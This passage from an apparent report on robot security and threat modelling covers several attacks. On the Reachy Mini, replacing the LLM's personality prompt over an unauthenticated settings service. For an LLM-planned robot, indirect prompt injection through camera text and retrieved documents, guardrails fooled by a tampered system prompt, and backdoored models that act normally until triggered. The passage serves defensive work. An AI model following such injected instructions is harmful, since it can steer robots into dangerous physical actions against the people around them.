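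The labels don't conflict, because the second follows the software testers' use of the term. Research on auditing AI models also applies the term to testers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a gray-box auditor can see limited internal information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts permission to fine-tune the model as a form of gray-box access.

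An evaluation should state what an attacker needs to know to use each flaw the testers found, because that determines who can use it. It should separately state what the testers knew, so that readers can judge how much it means when the testers find nothing.

Testers with the delivery robot's full source code might discover that a settings page lacks a login. If they write only "white-box test" in their report, the operator may conclude that an attacker would need the code too and give the flaw a low priority, although anyone with a browser could exploit it. Other testers, with only the WiFi password, might scan the robot for a day and find nothing. If they write only "black-box attacker", the operator can't tell that nobody read the code. A former employee who has read it might know of a page that the scan missed.

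Testers can also make an attack look easier than it is if they have read the code. They know exactly what a request should contain and may not notice how long an outsider would need to work it out. One remedy is to give the task to a colleague who has only the information the threat model allows the attacker, and time him. Akingbola and colleagues don't report such a test. The omission matters little for the Reachy Mini, because its makers publish the software and an attacker "without source access" could simply read it. If a robot's software is secret, an outsider could need weeks more work than the testers did.

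The attacker on the Reachy Mini's network needs to know how the settings service stores and applies a personality, but almost nothing about the model. On the three measures that Teixeira and colleagues used for the water tanks, he has little knowledge, can read almost nothing except the list of installed personalities that the service returns, and can change the one text that shapes all of the robot's answers.

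### Prototypes in people's homes

Akingbola and colleagues call the cause a "deployment gap". A developer opens a service to the local network so that colleagues can reach it during testing. The software then goes into a product, and nobody adds a login. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a similar explanation from the technical lead of LeRobot, the Hugging Face framework whose policy server appeared earlier. The lead said LeRobot had mostly been a research and prototyping tool, so deployment security had not been a strong focus.

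Whether the Lite has crossed that gap is debatable. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini documentation* calls it "the developer version". But Hugging Face's announcement, *Reachy Mini*, suggests building the robot "with friends and kids", and Geerling (2026), in *Testing Reachy Mini*, describes assembling one with his children's help. A developer's tool on a family's WiFi is exposed to the same visitors as any other device there.

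The researchers searched GitHub for robot projects built with three common web frameworks to see whether other developers make the same mistake. They examined 59 repositories and judged 12 to be genuine applications, but one had disappeared by the time they checked the code. Of the remaining 11, 10 let anyone change the system's state without a login. One was a receptionist robot that anyone could shut down, and another passed on motor commands. The eleventh project had the same weakness through its framework's default settings.

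All of these were hobby or student projects, so 10 out of 11 isn't an estimate of how many commercial robots have the flaw. The search also selected projects with a web interface, which leaves out robots that have no settings page to protect. Still, the result shows how easily people leave out the login when they use these three frameworks, none of which adds one automatically.

The paper first treats the Reachy Mini's open settings service as an isolated oversight, because another service in the same software listened only to the host, but later treats it as part of a wider pattern. JFrog's *The Reachy Mini daemon is vulnerable to an Unrestricted File Upload* (2026) supports the second view. It reports that the robot's background service accepted uploaded files without a login and listened on every network by default. That contradicts what Akingbola and colleagues saw on their Lite, perhaps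 because the versions or configurations differed. The makers fixed the upload flaw in version 1.8.2 of the robot's software.

### Proposed fixes

Akingbola and colleagues reported the settings flaw to Pollen Robotics privately before they submitted the paper, which doesn't mention a fix. They propose six changes, in order of priority:

1. Require a login token for every request to the settings service.
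2. Let the service accept connections only from the host unless the operator chooses otherwise.
3. Reject changes that come from an untrusted web page.
4. Log each change of personality and show it to the operator immediately.
5. Attach an authentication code to the personality files at installation, to reveal tampering.
6. Enforce the memory tool's restrictions in code.

The token gives the most protection, because it stops any web page or other device on the WiFi that doesn't have it. Malware on the host might still steal the token. The second change would have stopped the attack from the other device, but not the one from the host. It also wouldn't stop the web page if the owner opened it on the host, because the browser's request would come from an allowed computer.

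The authentication code helps only against someone who edits the files without going through the app and can't get the key. Owners are supposed to be able to create new personalities, so the app has to produce a valid code whenever someone saves one. If the service still accepts changes from anyone, the app will also produce a valid code for a personality that an attacker saves.

Showing changes to the operator would help even if the other measures fail. The owner would notice if the robot suddenly spoke Spanish, but might not notice one sentence added to a long prompt.

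### Guardrails that trust the system prompt

Akingbola and colleagues argue that a separate guardrail may not catch what a false prompt makes the model do, because a guardrail that treats the system prompt as legitimate may treat the attacker's instructions the same way. Suppose the prompt lists the rooms a robot may enter and the guardrail checks each plan against that list. An attacker who adds the medicine store to the list changes both the robot's plan and the standard it is checked against, so the plan passes the check.

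They name RoboGuard as an example, but its design avoids the simplest version of this problem. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* describes a second language model with its own system prompt. The designer writes safety rules into that prompt before the robot starts work, and users can't access it. The second model derives a formal specification $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ from these rules and the robot's map of its surroundings. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan $p$ against $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. If $p$ violates the specification, the robot follows a plan that satisfies it instead.

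The RoboGuard paper proves that the resulting plan always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever $p$ is. Replacing the planner's system prompt changes only $p$, so the proof still holds. But if the same settings page also controlled RoboGuard's rules, the attacker could change them, and the second model would derive a different specification $\phi'_{\text{safe}}$. The proof would then guarantee that the robot obeys the attacker's rules. The operator therefore has to keep the guardrail's configuration behind a separate login, and preferably on a separate computer.

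Even with its rules intact, RoboGuard can miss a danger if its second model fails to turn that danger into a specification. In some tests, for example, the model had to account for the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The published tests used a normal planner that the attacker had to jailbreak first, but a planner with a hostile system prompt could look for such gaps in every plan. RoboGuard checks plans for physical actions, so it also offers little protection against a desktop robot that misleads people by talking to them.

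### What network isolation prevents

Many WiFi access points offer client isolation, which blocks traffic between the wireless devices connected to them. Each device can still reach the Internet, so the Reachy Mini's host can use its cloud model, but a visitor's laptop can't open the settings page. Akingbola and colleagues say client isolation would have stopped their main attacker, but that it is off by default on many home networks. The home router in their test let the two devices connect.

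Isolation doesn't block requests from a program already running on the host, because they never cross the WiFi. It also doesn't stop the web page from saving a false personality if the owner opens the page on the host.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) advises households to keep smart gadgets on their own WiFi. This is harder to do with the Lite, because the open settings page is on the owner's PC. Moving the PC to a guest network without client isolation could make the page more exposed, since guests would be on the same network.

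Other routes into a robot don't use the local network. JFrog's *The Reachy Mini Bluetooth command handler is vulnerable* describes a flaw in the Reachy Mini software that an attacker could exploit over Bluetooth until version 1.10.0 fixed it. A robot can also be exposed through its maker's systems. *Prise de contrôle à distance* (2026) reports that the owner of a Yarbo robot mower had put it on a guest network with his own filters, but a security researcher found the mower's location through Yarbo's central system, and a journalist turned up at the owner's door.

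## How outsiders gained inside knowledge of commercial robots

An outsider can gain inside knowledge of a commercial robot by buying one. The owner can open the case, copy the software and read the robot's messages before it encrypts them. Tang and colleagues assumed an eavesdropper who learned traffic patterns from his own robot arm, but an owner can also find passwords and keys that work on other people's robots, and flaws that those robots share.

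Let $S$ be the information that is identical in every unit of a model, such as its software and message formats. Let $U_i$ be what is specific to unit $i$, such as its owner's WiFi password. Someone who buys unit 1 and studies it thoroughly has the knowledge

$$\mathcal{K} = S \cup U_1$$

He then has nearly white-box access to his own robot, except for any model that runs remotely, and gray-box access to every other unit. What he can do to unit 2 depends largely on whether the manufacturer put the keys in $S$ or in $U_2$.

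### Inside a Unitree G1

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot with a base price of about $13,500, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), founder of the security company Alias Robotics, took one apart, copied its files and monitored its programs and connections, as he describes in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), adds a Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre had found separately.

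The G1 protects the configuration files that control which programs it runs with two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses a 128-bit key that is the same in every G1. The search that recovered the key took less than 0.02 seconds, not counting the work of getting the files off the robot and understanding their format. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the key's effective strength at zero bits, because someone who has recovered it from one G1 can use it on any other, whereas a random 128-bit key would be infeasible to guess.

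The inner layer was harder to break. It scrambles the file with a stream of numbers whose starting value depends on the robot's own hardware identifiers. After more than 500 attempts, the researchers had identified the number generator, but not the formula for the starting value or an additional transformation. Mayoral-Vilches treats this as a success for Unitree's designers. The joint paper is more critical, noting that there are only $2^{32}$ possible starting values. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 72 minutes, although the right value would be little use without the missing transformation. The shared outer key alone therefore didn't let the researchers read other robots' files.

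Another shared key did give access to other robots. Unitree's G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs receive their WiFi settings from a phone over Bluetooth, and all use the same key to encrypt these messages. The set-up software also does not check the settings it receives, so anyone who has the key and comes within Bluetooth range can take full control of the robot. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that several of these models share firmware, so the owner of a robot dog can learn how to attack a humanoid.

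Owning the robot also let Mayoral-Vilches read its telemetry, the status data it sends to its maker. He captured this data inside the robot, just before TLS encrypted it. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, joints, orientation, programs and computer load. The data went to servers that he says are in China, and he found no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

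He gives the transmission rates to the two servers as 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. These may describe short bursts, but they can't be averages, because in ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, or about 2.5 and 0.4 kilobits per second. Those averages are far too low for video. Two or three status reports would account for less than a tenth of the data sent to the main server, which leaves most of it unexplained.

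The abstract of Mayoral-Vilches's report lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. The joint paper describes software that can record sound and stream video, but says the inspection was too limited to confirm that the robot was uploading either.

The G1 also has a conversation service that connects to a remote server without verifying the server's identity, which leaves it open to a man-in-the-middle attack. The researchers didn't test the attack, but the weakness is in its software, so anyone who finds it in one G1 can expect it in every other G1 running the same software version.

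Despite all this, Mayoral-Vilches rated the G1's security B+ and called it probably the most elaborate of any commercial robot. He also credited the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets when he compared it with the industry average, which is hard to reconcile with the shared keys.

Makris and Finisterre told Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company stopped replying in July, the same month Makris published the keys. The two researchers disclosed the whole attack on 20 September, and nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 27 August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a different Bluetooth takeover of the G1 EDU. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this attack needed no password and worked on firmware up to version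 1.5.2.

### One key for a whole fleet

Suppose it costs an attacker $c$ to extract a key from one robot, and the manufacturer has sold $N$ robots. If they all share one key, the attacker pays $c$ once, or $c/N$ per robot. If each robot has its own random key, the attacker has to obtain and open every robot, at a total cost of $Nc$.

The manufacturer can keep a list of the individual keys or compute each one from a master key $m$:

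$$k_i = F(m, \mathrm{id}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{id}_i$ is the robot's serial number and $F$ is a cryptographic function that nobody can run backwards to find $m$. The factory stores only $k_i$ in robot $i$ and keeps $m$ in its own protected hardware. Someone who opens robot 1 learns $k_1$ but can't compute $k_2$ without $m$, even if he knows robot 2's serial number.

This protection fails if the robot's software contains everything needed to compute the key. The inner layer of the G1's encryption seems to have this weakness. Anyone who recovers the full key formula from one robot would need only another robot's identifiers to decrypt that second robot's files.

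For Bluetooth set-up, the owner's phone also needs the robot's own key. A manufacturer could print it on a label inside the case for the owner to scan. This would have kept strangers from reaching the flaw in Unitree's set-up software. Anyone who had seen the label could still have exploited the flaw, so Unitree would also have had to fix the software.

Yarbo's robot mowers shared an administrator password. Makris found it and, from Germany, drove a 200-pound mower outside a house in New York State. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that his map showed more than 11,000 devices, while Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* puts the number of affected robots at about 6,000. Owners could change the password, but firmware updates reportedly reset it to the shared one. Yarbo accepted the core findings and moved to a separate password for each device, but it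 kept its own remote access to the mowers, so an attacker who broke into that system might still reach many of them at once.

### A vacuum owner with access to other people's homes

Individual credentials don't help if the server doesn't check which robot they belong to. Sammy Azdoufal, who owned a DJI Romo robot vacuum, had a genuine token, which is data that proved the device was his. DJI's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. Azdoufal could watch live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

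The vacuums exchange messages through a central server called a broker, using MQTT, a protocol common in household devices. Each message belongs to a topic, and a device subscribes to the topics it needs. Kumari's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* cites The Verge's finding that the encryption was intact but that the broker didn't restrict topics after login. The server checked that Azdoufal's token was valid, but not whether he was authorised to see a particular vacuum. The simplest rule is to refuse a request for a device's data unless the token belongs to that device.

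Without that rule, every Romo owner already had a credential that worked for the whole fleet. An attacker had to learn how the vacuum communicated with the server but didn't need to find a secret key shared by all the vacuums.

DJI confirms the flaw but says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that an internal review found it in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. The flaw also affected some of DJI's power stations. According to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*, DJI patched its servers on 8 and 10 February 2026, so owners didn't have to update anything. At least one other vulnerability was still under review when Kumari wrote. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI later promised Azdoufal $30,000.

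### AI tools and the cost of expertise

Besides buying the robot, an attacker has to understand its software, which traditionally took a specialist. In a 2026 paper with the same main title as the G1 study, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tried to show that AI has removed this barrier. They used CAI, an open-source AI agent that Alias Robotics develops, to examine three consumer robots, and listed 38 flaws:

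| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

The researchers rated the severity themselves and counted flaws liberally. They had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton's flaws. They inferred one of the window cleaner's flaws from its chip's usual settings and observed another only once. Two more entries are failures to comply with privacy law. Without these six, the total is 32.

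Many of the other vulnerabilities are serious. The mower had a maintenance service that gave full control to anyone on the local network. The mower's files contained login details shared by the whole fleet, and the maker's message broker still had its default administrator password. The researchers could list 267 other mowers from one mower and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The window cleaner accepted motor commands from anyone in Bluetooth range, so an attacker might be able to turn off the suction while the robot was attached to a window.

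Each exoskeleton had a unique ID, which anyone nearby could work out from the device's Bluetooth signal. They could then use the ID to get the owner's email address from the maker's server.

The AI-assisted work took about 7 hours in total, and the researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33. They acknowledge that these times are not controlled measurements. The abstract claims that such research would previously have taken months, which is much longer than their estimate. The only human assessment they report took about 5 hours on the exoskeleton and had similar results. CAI averaged a little over 2 hours per robot, so on this evidence it may have halved the time, whereas the researchers' estimate implies a cut to about a fifth.

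CAI received only the product name and access to the robot. It looked for connections, tested for weaknesses and helped develop attacks, while a human operator guided it and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the discoveries autonomous, but don't report how often the operator intervened. They are security specialists, so their results don't show what a beginner could do with the same tool.

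They also have an interest in the result, because the paper concludes that robots need AI-based defences and Alias Robotics develops a defence product for robots as well as CAI. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) supports the paper, but one of the paper's co-authors wrote it. It also mentions that IOActive's researchers found nearly 50 flaws in robots in 2017, including missing authentication and unsigned firmware updates. Human experts could evidently find such flaws before current AI tools existed.

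The Romo case is independent evidence, since Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* identifies the assistant as Claude Code. But Azdoufal is a software engineer, and nobody measured how long he would have taken without the assistant. His experience suggests that AI can help a programmer study his own robot, but it doesn't show that anyone can now hack one.

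All three robots in the 2026 study lacked basic authentication, so the 7-hour figure is weak evidence about well-protected robots. The researchers contacted the three makers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. The paper reports no fixes.

### Putting a date and a price on knowledge

In June 2025, Unitree could have assumed in a threat model that a passer-by didn't know its Bluetooth key. By August, Makris had published the key and that assumption was wrong, although the robots hadn't changed. An assumption about what an attacker knows should therefore include the date it was last checked, what it takes to obtain the knowledge, and what one purchased unit reveals about the others.

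In the cases above, the hardware alone costs about $2,000 for a Romo, according to Dagens, and about $5,000 for a Yarbo, according to Dr. Web's *Yarbo-Hack*.

| What the attacker obtains | Hardware needed | What it opens on other units | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer key of the G1's configuration files | One G1, about $13,500 | One of two layers of encryption, but no control | Published research since September 2025 |
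| Unitree's Bluetooth key | One affected robot | Full control of unpatched robots in range | No purchase needed since July 2025 |
| A Romo owner's token | One Romo, about $2,000 | Cameras, microphones and floor plans | DJI patched its servers in February 2026 |
| Yarbo's administrator password | One Yarbo, about $5,000 | Remote control of thousands of machines | Yarbo announced individual passwords in May 2026 |

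The price of one Romo, divided among nearly 7,000 vacuums, is about 29 cents per home. The labour is harder to estimate. Mayoral-Vilches withholds how he first got into the G1, for safety reasons, so readers can't tell whether that step took an afternoon or a month.

The price of a robot also affects how much the public knows about it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes another platform that has no published independent audit and no registered flaws. That platform may be secure, or outsiders may not have examined it closely. A threat model shouldn't treat the lack of published flaws as evidence that attackers know nothing.

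An evaluator can measure what one unit reveals by giving testers a single robot, recording their hours and expenses, and then letting them attack a second robot they have never opened. Anything learned from the first robot that still works on the second belongs in $S$. The evaluator should repeat the test after major software updates, which can add or remove a shared key.

When a company operates its own delivery robots, the public may not be able to buy one, but someone can steal one from the pavement. The stolen robot would contain the message format, command set and credentials it uses to reach the cloud model, but not the model's weights. If every robot has the same credentials, the thief can pose as any robot in the fleet.

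## A threat model and test plan for a ground robot with a cloud planner

An operator can't test every way into a robot, so it makes sense to start by mapping where data enter or leave the parts the operator controls. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) drew such a map in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* for a wheeled robot that takes its plans from a language model. The robot senses and moves. The operator runs an edge server, a computer near the robot that prepares requests and sends commands. The language model runs in another company's cloud.

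### The data-flow diagram

The map is a data-flow diagram, which shows where data go in a system but not how the software works. Its four kinds of element are processes, which change data; data stores, which keep them; data flows, which carry them; and external entities, which are people or systems outside the operator's control.

The edge server runs five processes. The user interface receives an instruction, and a vision encoder turns camera images and sensor data into a description of the scene. A prompt builder combines the instruction and the description with standing rules and earlier messages. An interaction manager sends the prompt to the cloud model and receives a plan, which the orchestrator turns into commands for the robot.

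Nagaraja and colleagues then drew two trust boundaries, lines at which data pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. One surrounds the edge server and the other the robot. The cloud model lies outside both, because the operator controls neither its weights nor the company that runs it. The researchers identify six crossings, each of which suits particular attackers:

| Crossing | What passes | Attackers well placed there |
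|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Instructions, status reports | Malicious or unwitting user; attacker on the network |
| Edge server and cloud model | Prompts, plans | Attacker on the network; the model itself |
| External camera and edge server | Video of the workspace | Someone who controls the camera or what it sees |
| External services and edge server or cloud model | Maps, weather, documents | Malicious or compromised service |
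| Edge server and robot | Commands, status, sensor data | Attacker on the network |
| Robot and surroundings | Movements, observations | Someone who alters the scene or the robot's hardware |

The paper's six classes of attacker include unwitting users, hardware attackers and the cloud model itself. An unwitting user might upload a file without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. A hardware attacker has physical access to the robot for long enough to insert a device between its camera and its computer. The cloud model counts as an attacker because the researchers treat its answers as potentially unsafe even when nobody has interfered with it.

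The classes specify an attacker's position but not what the attacker knows. Someone who alters messages between the edge server and the cloud model might already know the robot's command set or might have to work it out. The paper doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a tester has to.

### STRIDE at the link to the cloud model

STRIDE is a checklist of six threats, named for their initials. Spoofing means posing as someone or something else, and tampering means changing data. Repudiation means someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. The other three are information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains rights they shouldn't have.

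Not all of these threats apply to every element. In the mapping that Nagaraja and colleagues use, a process can be subject to all six, a data flow to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation. The link between the edge server and the cloud model involves one process (the interaction manager), one external entity (the model) and two data flows (prompts out, plans back). That makes 6 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 combinations of element and threat to consider.

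The threats below come from the paper. It doesn't list the knowledge each one requires, so the requirements in the last column are inferred from how each attack works.

| Threat | At this link | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | False address or certificate data lead the edge server to an impostor, who returns his own plans | Message format and valid commands |
| Tampering | An attacker on the link rewrites a prompt or replaces a safe plan | Message format, and valid commands to replace a plan |
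| Repudiation | The edge server keeps no tamper-evident logs, and the provider gives no proof of what its model answered | None |
| Information disclosure | Prompts carry mission details, scene descriptions and safety rules, which an eavesdropper may intercept or the provider may keep | None to read an unprotected link |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the link, or gets the model to reason or call tools until the server's buffers fill up | An address to flood, or how to provoke long answers |
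| Elevation of privilege | A malformed answer exploits a flaw in the interaction manager and runs code on the edge server | The flaw |

Repudiation affects what happens after an accident, not how the robot moves. If the robot hits someone, the operator can't prove whether the cause was the user's instruction, the model's plan or a change made on the network.

Attackers can use leaked information to carry out other attacks. A prompt that leaks the robot's safety rules and tool list gives an attacker most of what he needs to write a convincing false plan. An operator who treats the leak as a privacy problem and the false plan as a safety problem may not see that fixing the leak makes a convincing false plan harder to write.

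A tester using STRIDE would also ask whether someone could pose as the edge server to the cloud model. Nagaraja and colleagues mention that the key for the model service may sit unencrypted in the server's memory, but they don't say what a thief could do with it. At the least, the thief could send requests at the operator's expense.

Nagaraja and colleagues also file under tampering the case in which the model produces a dangerous plan and the edge server forwards it unchecked. This case fits that checklist category badly because it can happen without anyone changing any data. It also needs a different remedy, since authenticating the model's replies stops an impostor's plan but lets through a dangerous plan that really came from the model.

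The checklist doesn't rank the threats either. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) points out that STRIDE classifies attacks by the property they violate and leaves out their impact. A disclosed key may matter very little or let someone take over the brakes.

### Three chains of attack

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three ways in which an attack could travel from one crossing to another and end in a dangerous movement.

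In the first, a user types an instruction that misleads the cloud model, and the edge server passes the resulting plan to the robot. The researchers draw this as an attack tree with three conditions: the instruction reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing rejects the plan before the robot acts on it. All three must hold, so a defender can stop the attack by preventing any one of them.

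The second chain begins with text or a specially made image in front of the external camera. The vision encoder includes it in the scene description, which becomes part of the model's prompt. The text or image can therefore change the whole plan, whereas it might make an ordinary vision system misidentify an object.

In the third, the cloud model looks something up while planning, and a compromised service returns a document claiming that the site's rules suspend obstacle avoidance. The edge server can't observe this exchange, so the operator has no record that the model consulted the document.

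In all three cases the genuine model writes the harmful plan, so encrypting the link and authenticating the replies would stop none of them, although they would stop the man-in-the-middle attack on the vacuum. An independent check at the orchestrator could stop all three, because each plan passes through it before reaching the robot. The edge server also stores earlier messages for later prompts, so planted text can affect plans long after the attacker has gone.

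The researchers did not attack a robot in this analysis. They support each chain with published attacks, including RoboPAIR for the first. The experiments cited for the other two show that images and retrieved documents can mislead a language model, but they don't show that a misled model would send a robot off course. The finding that no component independently checks the plan applies to the system they diagrammed, which has no guardrail such as RoboGuard.

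The threat model excludes tampering with the model's training data or supply chain, teams of robots, physical destruction, attackers who already run privileged code, and attackers with a state's resources. Excluding poisoned models matters less because the threat model already treats every plan as untrusted, and a check that rejects a misled model's plan would reject the same plan from a poisoned one. But an attacker can poison a model so that it behaves well until a particular trigger appears in its input, and a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal the poisoning.

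### Nine tests for the delivery robot

The delivery robot has no edge server, so its link to the cloud model starts at the robot. A test plan for that link has to specify what each attacker on the network knows and can access, and then measure where the robot goes.

The testers need a fenced yard with a row of numbered doors, a painted kerb, a dummy parcel for number 14 and a stop button that doesn't depend on the network. They place a relay between the robot and the cloud model. First they check whether the robot connects to the relay with its normal settings. If it doesn't, they make it trust the relay's certificate for the tests that alter or delay messages. The testers should then state in the report that those results show what an attacker could do after the link's protection had failed.

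| Test | What changes | Knows | Reads | Alters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | Message format, command set | Requests and replies | Replies | 0 |
| Unknown format | Knowledge | Only what the robot is for | Requests and replies | Replies | 0 |
| No reading | Reading access | Message format, command set | Nothing | Replies | 0 |
| Altered requests | Altering access | Message format, command set | Requests and replies | Requests | 0 |
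| Altered requests with practice | Query budget, against "Altered requests" | Message format, command set | Requests and replies | Requests | 100 |
| Kerb | Physical goal | Message format, command set | Requests and replies | Replies | 0 |
| Kerb with delays | Altering access, against "Kerb" | Message format, command set | Requests and replies | Only the timing of replies | 0 |
| Eavesdropper | Starts a new series | The street and its addresses | Sizes and times of encrypted messages | Nothing | 0 |
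| Eavesdropper with a robot | Knowledge, against "Eavesdropper" | Also traffic recorded from an identical robot | Sizes and times of encrypted messages | Nothing | 0 |

Queries are trial requests that the attacker sends to the same cloud model before the run. Everyone who can read the link also gets one hour to watch it.

| Test | Physical goal | Counts as success | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
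| Reference, Unknown format, No reading | The parcel goes to number 16 | The robot releases it within a metre of door 16 | The relay forwards every message unchanged |
| Altered requests, with and without practice | The parcel goes to number 16 | The robot releases it within a metre of door 16 | The relay makes harmless edits of the same length |
| Kerb | The robot leaves the pavement | A wheel crosses the painted kerb | The relay forwards every message unchanged |
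| Kerb with delays | The robot leaves the pavement | A wheel crosses the painted kerb | The relay imposes the same delays at random moments |
| Both eavesdropper tests | A thief reaches the right door before the robot | The attacker names the right one of four doors in time | The attacker guesses without any traffic |

The controls separate the effect of the attack from other causes of the same result. Even without an attack, the model might misread a door number and deliver to number 16. Extra text in a request might confuse the model whatever the text said, so the control for altered requests also contains edits. Random delays show the effect of a poor connection alone, so any further increase in kerb crossings comes from the attacker's timing.

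In the test without reading access, the relay lets the attacker replace replies but hides every message from him. This is artificial, since an attacker who can replace replies on a real network can usually read unprotected messages too. But it isolates the value of reading, because he has to choose his false plan without knowing where the robot is or what it has just reported.

The test that sends the parcel to the wrong door uses a physically safe plan, so a collision check shouldn't stop it. The kerb tests use a dangerous movement to test whether the robot's own sensors overrule the plan. In the version with delays, every command that reaches the robot is genuine, but the robot may still cross the kerb if a command to wait arrives too late.

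The seven tests that alter or delay messages and the three relay controls each get 30 runs in the yard, for a total of 300. The two eavesdropper tests can share another 30 undisturbed journeys to doors chosen at random. At ten minutes each, the 330 runs take 55 hours, not counting the recordings from the second robot. If an attack never succeeds in 30 independent runs, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Guessing would give 7 or 8 correct doors out of 30 on average, so the eavesdropper needs at least 13 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

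The runs are not independent if one person carries out all of them. Once he has worked out the message format, he will succeed every time, so 30 successes would be little evidence of how other attackers would do. Six testers with five runs each would be better, and each should do the "Unknown format" test before anyone shows him the format. The time each tester takes to produce his first working reply is also worth recording, because it measures how long a secret format delays an attacker.

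Suppose the attack works in 28 of 30 runs in the reference test, 26 when the attacker doesn't know the message format in advance, and 3 when he can't read the messages. The operator could conclude that keeping the format secret does little against someone who can watch the link for an hour, and that hiding the messages does much more. The format might still matter when the messages are hidden, because an attacker who can read them can learn the format from them. Changing one assumption at a time misses cases like this, where one advantage makes up for the lack of another. A further test that removes both advantages would show whether the three remaining successes depended on knowing the format in advance.

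Testing for repudiation needs no extra runs. The testers can give an investigator the robot's logs from ten attacked runs and ten control runs, in random order, and ask which runs were attacked. Repeating this with different runs and adding the cloud provider's logs would show how much the provider's logs help. It is better to test elevation of privilege on a bench, where a malformed answer can crash the software while no moving robot is attached. If code from such an answer runs on the robot, the limits in the "Alters" column no longer hold.

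### Points for secrecy

A company with 20 possible attacks and a budget for three fixes also needs to rank the attacks. Car makers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering. The standard covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021), so applying it to a pavement robot goes beyond its scope.

One of the standard's example methods rates an attack's feasibility by adding points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. A total of up to 13 means "high" feasibility, 14 to 19 "medium", 20 to 24 "low" and 25 or more "very low". For knowledge, public information scores 0, restricted 3, confidential 7 and strictly confidential 11. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), restricted information might circulate between organisations, while only a limited number of people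 have strictly confidential information.

Take the attacker in the reference test, who replaces the model's replies on a badly protected link. Suppose he needs up to a week, is proficient without being an expert, uses an ordinary laptop, and has to be near the robot while it passes, which gives him a "moderate" window of opportunity. If the message format is confidential, he could get it from an insider or work it out from recordings. These are the totals, using the values that Breier and Hou reproduce from the standard:

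| Factor | Range of points | Format public | Confidential, from an insider | Confidential, worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–19 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0–11 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| Feasibility | | High | Medium | High |

If nothing else changes, making the format confidential lowers the rating from high to medium for an attack that relies on the format document. An attacker who works out the format from recordings doesn't need the document. This takes him up to a month instead of a week, but his attack is still rated high. In the standard's example, a result that can be reached by several routes gets the highest feasibility rating among them, so keeping the format secret doesn't change the final rating.

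The result depends on judgements that two engineers could easily make differently. If decoding the format takes an expert, that route rises to 14 points and becomes medium. If an engineer calls the window "easy" (1 point) because the robot passes the same café every day, the first two totals fall to 5 and 12, and both are rated high. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways.

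The score for time also jumps from 4 for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes up to six months. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies* follows an older scale and lists 10 for the longer period. If decoding took two months, the attack would total 24 and rate low on the current scale, but total 17 and rate medium on the older one. A rating therefore needs to include the scale as well as the total.

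### The knowledge that CVSS takes for granted

The same standard also lets engineers rate feasibility with the exploitability formula from CVSS version 3.1, which the Reachy Mini's score also used. For the false replies, with the attacker on the same WiFi and the difficulty of getting onto the link counted as high complexity, the formula gives

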